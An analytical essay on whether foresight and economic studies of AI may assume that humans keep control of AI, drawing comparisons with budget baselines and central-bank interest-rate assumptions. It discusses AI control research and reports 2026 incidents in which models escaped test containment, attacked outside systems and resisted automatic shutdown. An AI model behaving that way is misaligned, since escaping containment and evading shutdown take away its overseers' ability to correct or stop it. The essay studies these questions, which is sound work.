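# When Foresight Studies May Assume That AI Stays Under Human Control

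## What it means to hold controllability fixed

Foresight is the organized study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments, think tanks, companies and academic economists practice it, mostly with scenarios, formal models and expert panels. Many foresight studies of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that people will remain able to oversee AI systems, and to correct or stop them, for the whole period the study covers. This premise is the control assumption. Only some authors state it explicitly.

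Every study of the future holds some conditions fixed. A forecaster of tax revenue usually assumes that tax law won't change, and few people would call her forecast biased for that. Assuming that people keep control of advanced AI may be different, because losing control would probably matter more than anything the study set out to measure.

### What a foresight study delivers

*A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, uses "futures" for systematic thinking about what may come and "foresight" for the tools, such as horizon scanning (gathering intelligence about the future) and scenarios. Outside that office, most people use "foresight" for both. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the 2025 edition that officials who regularly think about the future in this way can deliver "more effective and resilient policy".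 Someone designing a retraining program, for instance, wants to know whether it would still work if AI took over half of all office tasks, and whether it would waste money if AI took over hardly any.

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future might go. Analysts usually write several that differ sharply, so that an official can test a policy against each. Scenarios don't need probabilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives none for its scenarios. A forecast, by contrast, is an estimate of what will actually happen, preferably with a probability attached.

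A conditional result lies between the two: it holds only if a named premise is true. Climate scientists call such a result a projection and distinguish it from a prediction. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* reprints the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definitions of both. A climate prediction estimates how the climate will actually evolve, usually in probabilities, while a climate projection simulates how it would respond to a scenario of future emissions. That scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized" (European Commission Joint Research Centre, *Climate projection*). If the world cuts its emissions, a projection of severe warming under high emissions no longer applies, but it does not become false.

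A little notation shows what a conditional result leaves open. Let X be the quantity that a study estimates, say national income in 2045, and let p be the probability that people keep control of AI until then. The average that a forecaster wants is

E[X] = p · E[X | control kept] + (1 − p) · E[X | control lost]

where "control lost" stands for the excluded case, meaning all the futures in which control partly or wholly fails. An author who makes the control assumption estimates E[X | control kept] and nothing else. The error in treating that number as a forecast is (1 − p) times the difference between the two conditional averages. So the error is small when control is close to certain, or when X would come out much the same either way. It can be large even at a high p, if losing control would change X enough. In the worst futures national income may not be a sensible thing to measure at all,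 and then the formula understates the problem.

### Control, alignment and loss of control

The most widely shared definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. The report defines control as the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. Controllability is whether people have that ability over AI systems. It depends on the system itself, who is watching it, what it can access and whether anyone has the authority to switch it off.

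Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. They add that the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. A system can therefore serve its user faithfully and still be misaligned from everyone else's point of view.

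An AI can be aligned or controllable without being both, though people often treat the two as the same thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that nobody intended, so it was misaligned, but the researchers could still stop it at any time. Some safety researchers want to keep far more capable systems under control even if those systems are misaligned. They assume that a system might be misaligned and try to contain it, for instance by monitoring the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or by building a documented case that the model could not subvert the measures meant to contain it. This field is called "AI control", and Bengio and colleagues still described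 it as nascent in February 2026.

The opposite combination is a system that has the right aims but does something its operators cannot stop in time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunctions". They expect pure malfunctions to occur occasionally even if somebody solves the alignment problem, because these are difficult to rule out in advance. For example, an AI system that schedules power for a regional grid may aim at exactly what its operators want, but if it passes one corrupted reading to a hundred other automated systems, the damage may spread faster than any human can intervene. A system may also escape human control while doing what its instructor intends, if a person deliberately tells it to escape out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free.

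In foresight studies, authors often write "assume that alignment is solved" when their results need the control assumption, or the other way round. Aligned systems can still malfunction, and controlled systems can still be misaligned. In the second case, somebody has to keep paying to contain them, and an economic model should include that cost.

Loss of control is a stronger idea than a lapse in control. For Bengio and colleagues it means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to be present together:

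- the system has capabilities that could undermine human control;
- it has a propensity to use them that way, through misalignment or because someone directs it to;
- people have deployed it where it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to do harm.

The coin-collecting agent had an unintended goal but lacked the other two. Experts disagree widely about how likely the full combination is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

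Loss of control has no settled definition. Stix and colleagues compared the wordings in laws, policy documents and research papers and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be, whether it is control or oversight that fails, and whether people can recover. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, loss of control is not necessarily irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with two dimensions: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation", at the low end, causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example.

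The assumption of "no loss of control" is rather vague until the author specifies what degree of loss it rules out. Ruling out extinction is a modest assumption. Most economic models need something close to a much stronger one, that no bounded loss-of-control event will happen over twenty years, because an event that badly damaged a national economy would also disrupt the growth path.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the measures people have set up, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. A scenario in which firms and ministries hand nearly all their decisions to AI while the economy booms might satisfy its author's control assumption as written and still describe a passive loss of control.

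### Three ways to treat controllability

A foresight study can let controllability vary, so that humans keep control of AI in some of its scenarios and lose it in others. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this. Whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended" is part of one of its six critical uncertainties, the factors that its analysts judged both highly important and highly uncertain.

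She can instead say openly that she is holding controllability fixed. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates how much faster an economy of autonomous AI agents would grow than one limited to AI tools. The estimate assumes that the agents are safe and aligned. Sytsma calls that assumption unproven and so presents the result as an upper bound.

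A researcher can also hold controllability fixed without saying so. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, works out who would own the world's wealth once machines can replace all human labor. It never names human control of those machines as a premise, though Trammell and Patel do present the essay as exploring what follows from one model of inequality.

A reviewer can usually tell how a study treats control by checking whether it includes a branch in which control fails and, if not, whether it names control as a condition. If it does neither, she has to ask which of its conclusions would still hold if people could not correct or stop the AI systems. Some papers fall in between. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the forces their model omits, alongside business cycles and financial disruptions, so the reader knows that these risks are missing but not how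 much of the result depends on leaving them out.

A study doesn't always need to state its assumptions. For example, a study of how schools will use AI tutors next year can leave unstated its assumption that there will be no world war. An unstated assumption is a problem when it is doubtful and the study's conclusions depend on it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of the control assumption argue that every study has to limit its scope. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and explained that they meant to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Readers don't take this omission as a claim that AI poses no threat to privacy. An economist can likewise study what happens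 to wages or inequality if people keep control, and leave the other case to someone else. In the defenders' view, stating the assumption openly avoids misleading readers, because anyone who doubts it can disregard the result.

The critics answer that this condition removes the outcome that matters most. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz reconstructs eight premises behind their main conclusion and marks four as implicit. Two of those four are that humans remain the main holders of capital and that they stay in control of their decisions in a world where machines outthink them. He accepts that the conclusion follows from all eight premises and that the discussion is worth having. But he objects that the premises exclude the dynamics on which everything else depends, and leave a question about how wealth is distributed among humans, which he thinks is the wrong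 question to ask about such a world.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) extends the complaint to most economic modeling of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Kulveit thinks such models leave the people who rely on them more confused than if they had admitted the subject is hard to think about. In a comment below the essay, he gives the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's piece, of which control is only a part, roughly a 1% chance of holding if events follow their default course.

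There are two complaints here. The first is that a study doesn't state its assumption that AI stays under human control, which an author can fix by adding a sentence. The second would remain even if every author stated the assumption. The author would still have spent effort on a future that may be unlikely, and readers would quote the growth figure and soon forget that it depends on the assumption.

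Which side is right probably varies from study to study, and three arguments bear on it. The argument from division of labor is that an agency may leave out the failure of control when another agency has the job of studying it. The argument from relevance is that an author may leave it out when including it would not change what her reader ought to decide. The argument from low consensus starts from the wide disagreement among experts about how hard alignment is. Some people would hold controllability fixed because nobody can put an agreed number on it, and others would vary it for the same reason.

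## Is controllability like a policy variable?

People who defend the control assumption often compare it with the revenue forecaster's assumption that tax law won't change. The comparison holds if controllability is a policy variable, something the user of a study can set, such as a tax rate or a law.

### Why forecasters hold policy fixed

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates for Congress what bills would cost. It starts from a baseline, a projection of spending, revenue and debt that assumes existing laws generally stay in place. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, CBO makes this assumption so that the baseline can serve as a benchmark for proposed legislation. The effect of a bill is the difference between the budget projected with the bill and the baseline.

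Several statutes also require CBO to use this method, even when lawmakers are unlikely to stick with current law. *Baseline 101*, an explainer from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal watchdog, adds that the rule keeps CBO neutral about what future policy should be. CBO often publishes alternative scenarios alongside the baseline for readers who want to know where the budget is really heading.

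A baseline can also serve as a warning. In *Current Services Estimates*, the White House budget office (OMB) stresses that its baseline is not a prediction, but says it can show what problems lie ahead if policy doesn't change. CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of national income in 2026 to 120% in 2036, well past the 1946 record of 106%. This projection is useful partly because Congress can act to prevent that rise.

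But CBO does not hold everything fixed. In the same outlook, it projects that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will cut its main interest rate in 2026, and that productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI. Congress passes tax laws, but it doesn't vote on the Fed's interest rate or on how useful AI will be, so CBO estimates both. An economist who followed CBO's practice would hold AI legislation fixed and estimate whether AI stays controllable.

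### How a baseline changed the price of a tax bill

Even a true policy variable can mislead if the analyst fixes it at a convenient value. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. A current-law baseline assumes that taxes rise when the cuts expire, so the revenue lost by extending them is counted as a cost. Extending them costs nothing on a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that the cuts continue.

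The Senate's budget resolution let the chairman of its Budget Committee choose the second kind of baseline. CBO (2025) estimated that the whole Senate bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over ten years, measured against a baseline that already extended 26 provisions of the 2017 law. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported CBO's estimate that the same bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion relative to current law. Almost all of the gap comes from the finance title, the part of the bill that contained the tax cuts.

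| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | If the 2017 cuts expire in the baseline | If they continue in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title alone | up by nearly $3.5 trillion | down by $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | up by nearly $3.3 trillion | down by $0.5 trillion |

Households would have paid the same taxes and the Treasury would have borrowed the same money in both columns. About $3.8 trillion depended on whether the extension was counted as an effect of the bill. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025) gives the figures for the finance title. It is a letter to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, who had asked whether the title would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits and whether it would keep adding to them after 2034. Both answers were yes against current law and no against the chairman's baseline. In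 February 2026 CBO estimated that the law as enacted would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over 2026–2035, including the effects of changes in the economy and the extra interest.

A study that assumes AI stays controllable resembles the chairman's baseline more than CBO's. To keep AI under control, companies have to test and monitor their systems and sometimes delay or cancel a release. A baseline that assumes this work succeeds makes control appear to require no effort. If a finance ministry then uses the study to decide whether to fund an AI safety agency, the agency will appear to cost money and achieve nothing, because the baseline already includes its benefit.

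A "current law" baseline also needs more specification than its name suggests. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, so a baseline that followed the law strictly would show them running out of money. The rules that OMB follows therefore carry this year's funding forward and adjust it for inflation. They also extend certain excise taxes past their expiry dates, along with older benefit programs that cost more than $50 million a year. Congress wrote these exceptions into law and OMB lists them, so readers can look them up. Studies that assume AI stays controllable rarely include a comparable list.

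### Interest rates that nobody expected to stay constant

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about the interest rate that it sets itself. Goodhart (2009), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, distinguishes three options: the rate stays at its latest level, it follows the path that financial markets expect, or it follows a path that the bank's own committee chooses. Most countries began with the constant rate.

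*The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) describes how the Bank of England assumed a constant interest rate in its forecasts until August 2004. The Bank looked for the rate that, if held constant, would bring inflation to the target eight quarters later, and treated it as the right rate for today. The committee had only one number to vary and didn't have to reveal its plans for the next year.

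But these projections often undermined their own assumption of a constant rate. In February 2004 the Bank assumed a constant rate of 4% and projected that inflation would reach its 2% target in two years and then keep rising. If the projection was right, a new one made a year later with the rate still at 4% would show inflation passing 2% after one more year and overshooting in the year after that, so the committee would have reason to raise the rate. Markets already expected an increase later in 2004, and the Bank made one.

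Fixing the interest rate caused problems in formal models too. If people in the model are forward-looking, a fixed rate often leaves the price level undetermined, so the model yields no unique forecast of inflation. If they instead base their expectations on the past, inflation often spirals. Woodford traces both problems to an interest rate that doesn't respond to inflation. On that view, replacing the constant rate with the path that markets expect doesn't help much, because that path doesn't respond to inflation either.

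In a 2005 draft under the same title, Goodhart says the strongest argument against assuming a constant interest rate is that most people often don't expect rates to stay constant. Central banks sometimes signaled a rate increase in their statements while publishing a forecast based on no increase. Still, he thought the assumption had done some good. The Bank's committee disliked publishing a forecast that missed the target two years ahead, so assuming a constant rate virtually forced it to act at once. Goodhart saw this as a benefit because he blamed the inflation of earlier decades mainly on governments and central banks that did too little, too late. He also found that the constant rate had predicted actual rates better than the market path at horizons beyond a year, even though the market path was the more logical assumption. The constant rate also did little harm when rates really were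 constant. The Herald gives March 2009 to August 2016 as a period when it could be a useful assumption.

Most of the banks changed their method anyway. The Bank of England moved to the market path in 2004. Norway's central bank in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007 followed New Zealand's in publishing their own forecasts of the interest rate. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) argues that the public learns most from an unconditional forecast of the rate and least from conditional forecasts of any kind. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review the Bank commissioned, found that the Bank's main forecast still rested on the market path, with the constant rate used as a side scenario. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, advised the Bank to give the main forecast less prominence and to warn the public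 very clearly whenever the committee doesn't believe one of its assumptions.

An interest rate is about as pure a policy variable as exists, and a central bank can hold its own rate constant if it wants to. But assuming a constant rate produced poor forecasts whenever the forecast itself gave the bank a reason to change the rate. So showing that somebody can set controllability is not enough to justify the control assumption. An author who projects that AI agents will run most companies by 2040, while assuming that the oversight arrangements of 2026 still apply, may be repeating the Bank's mistake of February 2004.

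### What the British scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science left any intervention by the UK government out of its 2026 scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. CBO uses the same reasoning for budgets. If a scenario already contained a British law on AI safety, a department testing such a law couldn't see what difference it made.

Yet controllability varies across the same scenarios, from AI systems that often evade human control to systems that remain within it. The policies of other governments vary too. In one scenario allied countries agree on shared safety standards, while in another an arms race between the United States and China takes priority over safety. The office doesn't state a rule for sorting these factors, but its choices imply that a study should hold fixed what its reader decides and vary the rest.

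What the rule holds fixed depends on the reader. A minister in London doesn't decide how a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains its models. For an official in Washington, the rule would also fix American safety standards, and for the head of an AI company it would fix the company's safety budget. It wouldn't fix "AI remains controllable" for any of these readers, because standards and budgets influence whether AI stays controllable but don't determine it. The office finds that AI could cause serious, potentially even existential, harm without government intervention. If it had left intervention out and also held controllability fixed, it would have assumed the problem was solved before any department had tested a policy.

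The true counterpart of a current-law baseline would be a study that assumes today's AI rules and safety budgets continue and estimates how controllable AI will be as a result. If the estimate were alarming, it would serve the purpose OMB describes, which is to warn about what happens if policy doesn't change. The control assumption instead fixes the result and leaves the rules and budgets unspecified.

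### A fact, an effort or an outcome

The assumption that AI stays controllable may mean that alignment turns out to be technically easy, that people put enough work into safety, or that people keep control in the end, for whatever reason. The comparison with policy works better for some of these meanings than for others.

In the first essay of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what solving it would require. He has in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Four conditions have to hold together:

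- **Safety:** people avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** some people have access to the main benefits that superintelligent AI could bring.
- **Creation:** somebody has built superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities.

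People can also escape disaster without solving the problem. In Carlsmith's terms, they "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They "handle" it if they build such agents safely but can't safely use the agents' main capabilities, perhaps using them only for mathematics or in very restrictive environments. They might still get most of the benefits by other means, such as weaker AI systems or enhanced human brains. Carlsmith calls staying safe but forgoing the benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary.

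The assumption that alignment is easy is a claim about what happens when engineers train AI systems in certain ways. Research may reveal how hard alignment is, and better methods may make it manageable, but policymakers can't choose how hard the problem is to begin with. The comparison with a policy variable therefore fails. A member of Congress who dislikes CBO's baseline can vote for a different law, but a reader who learns that alignment is harder than a study assumed can only set the result aside. An author who assumes that alignment is easy has in effect taken a side in a scientific dispute. Climate scientists have a similar unknown in how much the planet warms when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, and they publish a range for it.

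The comparison to a policy variable works best for the assumption that enough people do enough safety work. Companies decide how many researchers and how much computing power to devote to safety, and governments can fund such work or require outside tests before a release. A study could assume, for example, that the leading developers spend a fifth of their computing power on safety research, and then compare what happens under different tax or labor policies. That premise is much like a tax rate because somebody sets it, and a reader who disagrees can ask for another run that assumes a tenth.

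The problem here is the word "enough". A fifth of all computing power is a specific level of effort, but "enough effort" means whatever level succeeds, so assuming it includes an unstated claim about how hard alignment is. This is like assuming "whatever tax rate balances the budget" without checking that such a rate exists. If alignment is very hard, perhaps no amount of work would be enough by 2040.

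Making a system safe also takes extra time and resources, known as the "alignment tax." Carlsmith's Safety condition requires this tax to be low enough that no loss of control follows, given the competition that actually exists. Careful developers can do everything right and still fall behind reckless ones. So a British study that assumes a given level of British safety spending settles only a small part of what determines whether AI stays under control.

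**Whether people keep control** is an outcome, not a policy variable. A central bank sets an interest rate and hopes for 2% inflation. A forecaster who assumed 2% every year wouldn't help the bank find out whether its rate would achieve that. Whether people keep control depends on how hard alignment is, how much work they do, what their rivals do, and probably some luck. Carlsmith says explicitly that solving alignment in his sense doesn't guarantee that people will keep control, even for the next few decades. By the time one actor has solved it, a rogue AI may already be loose, or that actor may have too little power compared with less cautious ones.

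Assuming that people keep control also leaves open how they keep it. They may have solved alignment, confined superintelligent agents to a laboratory, or never built any. Economists can't ignore the difference, because national income could vary enormously among the three cases. Sytsma's growth estimate for RAND, for example, requires autonomous agents at work throughout the economy. A study that assumes growth from superintelligent workers can't also assume that people are safe because they never built them.

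The outcome also depends on which people keep control. Carlsmith's Benefits condition requires only that some humans could use superintelligent AI for good, so a totalitarian regime that uses it mainly for bad purposes would satisfy the condition. An AI general that invades a neighboring country because a dictator wanted it to is not rogue in his sense. He also does not count a willing transfer of power to AI as a loss of control, though Bengio and colleagues might count it as a passive loss of control. An author who assumes "no loss of control" under Carlsmith's definition could therefore be describing a country where AI systems run the companies, the courts and the army.

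The comparison with policy works somewhat better for the question of which people control AI. The law determines who may own AI systems, who may give them orders and how the state taxes the proceeds. When Trammell and Patel ask who would own the world's wealth, they must assume that machines will keep obeying their owners and that courts will keep protecting the owners' property. An author can hold property law fixed, as CBO would, because a legislature can change it, but the comparison doesn't extend to the machines' obedience, which no legislature can secure by passing a law.

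### Forecasters also fix things that nobody sets

Defenders of the control assumption have a good reply, which is that forecasters hold many things fixed that their readers can't set. A budget forecast normally assumes there will be no world war without saying so, and nobody objects. In February 2026, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told reporters that his agency expects the Federal Reserve to remain independent and has built this into its projections. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that he also acknowledged the risk to long-term interest rates if that independence came into question. The Bank of England's forecast takes future exchange rates and commodity prices as given, even though British officials don't set the world price of oil.

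OMB goes further and holds its economic forecast fixed even though it knows that the policies under study would change the economy through taxes and spending. It uses the same forecast for its baseline and for the president's proposals. OMB concedes that two forecasts would be reasonable from an economic point of view, but agencies would then have to prepare two sets of estimates, and readers would struggle to separate the effects of a policy from the effects of a different forecast.

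So an author can defend the control assumption without pretending that controllability is a policy variable. She then needs the kinds of reasons that justify these other assumptions, rather than those that justify holding tax law fixed. Swagel assumes the Fed will stay independent because he expects it to, which is a judgment about probability. OMB makes its assumption for convenience and clarity, which is a good reason as long as the feedback it ignores is modest. Peace is a safe assumption for a forecast of sales tax revenue because a great war in the next few years is unlikely, because it would disrupt each of the finance ministry's options in much the same way, and because planning for it is the defense ministry's job. Similar reasons probably justify assuming control in a study of AI tutors in next year's classrooms. The assumption is harder to justify in a study of the whole economy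 in 2045, if only because twenty years leave much more room for things to go wrong.

Assumptions of this sort sometimes fail. Bernanke names the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine among the shocks behind the Bank of England's recent forecasting errors. He thinks large errors were probably inevitable in those years, and other central banks did about as badly. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios next to its main forecast, including some that show what happens if the things it takes as given turn out differently. An economist who privately sees a one-in-five chance that people will lose control of AI by 2045, but publishes only the case in which they keep it, would fall short of that standard.

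Whether a study can fairly assume peace also depends on its purpose. The finance ministry can assume it when comparing two sales tax rates, but a defense ministry that assumed it when comparing two air-defense systems would always choose the cheaper one.

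## Testing whether controllability can be separated from what is studied

A finance ministry may have good reasons to assume that people keep control of AI and still publish numbers that are wrong even if that assumption holds. If it forecasts national income for a world where people keep control, its figures for adoption, regulation and the speed of AI progress should describe that world too. General forecasts of those things cover every future, including the ones the ministry has excluded. An economist who uses them without adjusting them is assuming that adoption, regulation and progress don't depend on whether AI is controllable.

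### Learning that control held, and imposing it

An overall forecast is the average of the forecasts with and without control, weighted by the probability of each case (the law of total expectation). This works only if the forecast with control is an average over the futures in which control holds, and those futures may not be typical.

Suppose that rapid and slow AI progress are equally likely. People keep control with probability 0.70 if progress is rapid and 0.95 if it is slow, say because slow progress leaves more time to fix safeguards. Multiplying out these invented numbers gives four kinds of future:

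| | Control kept | Control lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Slow progress | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.825 | 0.175 | 1.000 |

If control holds, the probability of rapid progress is 0.35/0.825, or about 42%. An economist who assumes control should therefore use 42%, even if every forecaster she consults puts the probability at 50% before assuming control. Most of the futures she excludes involve rapid progress (0.15/0.175, or about 86%).

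Moving from 50% to 42% is called conditioning. She supposes she has learned that control held, and asks what else is then likely to be true. She could instead set control, which means imagining that somebody imposes it whatever else happens. When a barometer reads high, sunshine is more likely, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the weather. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(rapid | control) is the probability after learning that control held, and P(rapid | do(control)) is the probability after imposing it.

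In the example, speed affects control but control doesn't affect speed, so imposing control leaves the chance of rapid progress at 50%. Researchers who assume control but keep the 50% are imposing control, and should say so. They can reasonably ask what the economy would look like if somebody guaranteed control at any speed, but the answer doesn't describe the futures in which people actually keep control.

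How much the difference matters depends on the numbers. Suppose that, with control, national income in 2045 is 300 under rapid progress and 150 under slow progress, where today's income is 100. Imposing control gives an average of 225. Conditioning on it gives about 214, so the study that imposes control comes out about 5% higher. If the chance of keeping control under rapid progress were 0.30 instead of 0.70, the conditional average would fall to 186, and the imposed one would be 21% higher. As long as control doesn't affect speed, the general formula is

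E[X | control kept] = E[X | control imposed] + Cov(c, x) / p

where x is income at a given speed if people keep control, c is the chance of keeping control at that speed, and p is the overall chance of keeping it. Cov(c, x) is the covariance, which is negative when control is least likely in the futures where income would be highest. If c is the same at every speed, the covariance is zero and the economist can use the general forecast of speed without any correction. That is what it means for controllability to be separable from speed.

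An imposed result also can't be used in the law of total expectation, which requires expectations conditional on control being kept or lost. If income falls to 100 whenever control is lost, the correct overall forecast is 0.825 × 213.6 + 0.175 × 100, or about 194. A reader who finds 225 in a study that "assumes control", and weights it by 0.825 to allow for her own doubts, gets about 203 because she has used the imposed result in place of the conditional expectation, 213.6.

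"We impose control" is also incomplete until the author says how control is achieved, because the method can affect the chance of rapid progress. If governments secure control by slowing AI development, that chance falls. If engineers find a method that takes few resources and works at any speed of development, the chance stays the same or perhaps rises.

### How control reaches the ordinary variables

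Real studies contain many variables besides speed. The method behind the British scenarios for 2030 required analysts to ask which of these factors go together. For the original set, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The analysts tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The analysts would have had little reason to discard the other 19 if safety, capability, adoption and the rest had been unrelated.

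Assuming control can also exclude the fastest AI progress, as it does in the 2026 set of five scenarios. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Control is weak in Open Frontier and Take-Off. An economist who keeps only the scenarios in which AI stays mostly under control therefore loses Take-Off, the only one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If she wants a scenario with both fast progress and control, she has to write it herself and explain why safety kept up. The office attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so this doesn't prove that fast progress makes control unlikely. And in Open Frontier, rogue systems do serious damage even though progress is slow.

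The office says that public trust could be one of the most important factors in how widely people use AI. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety concerns lead organizations to give AI limited access and autonomy, and AI adds very little to economic growth. In Take-Off, an arms race speeds up adoption even though the systems have concealed goals and already control much critical infrastructure. Weak control may therefore reduce adoption or accompany a great deal of it, probably depending on whether people notice the problem and whether they think they can wait. An economist who lowers adoption in scenarios where control is weak is assuming that people notice the problem.

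The outlook for US regulation is ambiguous in the same way. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down after several incidents with rogue agents. In the same week, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A forecaster who had known in June that these incidents were coming might reasonably have raised her estimate of the chance of strict regulation, but she would have been less sure how far to raise it.

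Companies restrict AI systems when they doubt that they can control them, and this costs money. By default, OpenAI requires employees who use its coding agent to run an automatic reviewer, which refers risky-looking actions back to the person in charge. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company's safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead during development. A study that extrapolates AI costs from the years before such monitoring may therefore leave out the cost of control.

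### The OpenAI pause of 2026

The clearest recent case of control affecting the speed of progress began in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company: "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

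Then on September 20 an agent in a training run, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

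OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the halt from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without any internet connection and has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

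OpenAI itself had made a small assumption about control. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, which says its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and this second assumption was correct. When the first proved false, OpenAI changed its training schedule within days. Anyone who had forecast the company's progress that autumn while assuming that control would not change would have had no reason to expect the new schedule.

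The direct effect on AI progress was probably small. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, an eleven-day delay is about a tenth of a doubling, which leaves that length roughly 7% shorter than it would have been. The effect would be that large only if the whole industry had stopped, which it didn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the sort of behavior that might require a pause.

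Future pauses could be longer. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became normal practice, the speed of progress would depend directly on how good the evidence of control was. For now it is one company's proposal, and OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases.

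The episode also shows that the worked example was too simple. The example let speed affect control but not the reverse, whereas here a failure of control slowed progress. Control may hold because nothing ever goes wrong, in which case developers never need to pause and progress is faster than the general forecast suggests. It may also hold because developers pause whenever something goes wrong, which makes progress slower. So although the correction lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 42% in the example, an economist can't assume it always will, and needs a view on why control held.

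### Does a short horizon solve the problem?

Defenders of the control assumption may accept all this for forecasts about 2045 but not for forecasts about next year. They might say that controllability changes too slowly to affect a twelve-month forecast.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, provides a good measure of how much can change in that time. It rates a model by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold in a year. METR (2026) had put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little more than a threefold increase in a year. For a forecaster who was comfortable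 with one year at the old pace, the equivalent is now about six months.

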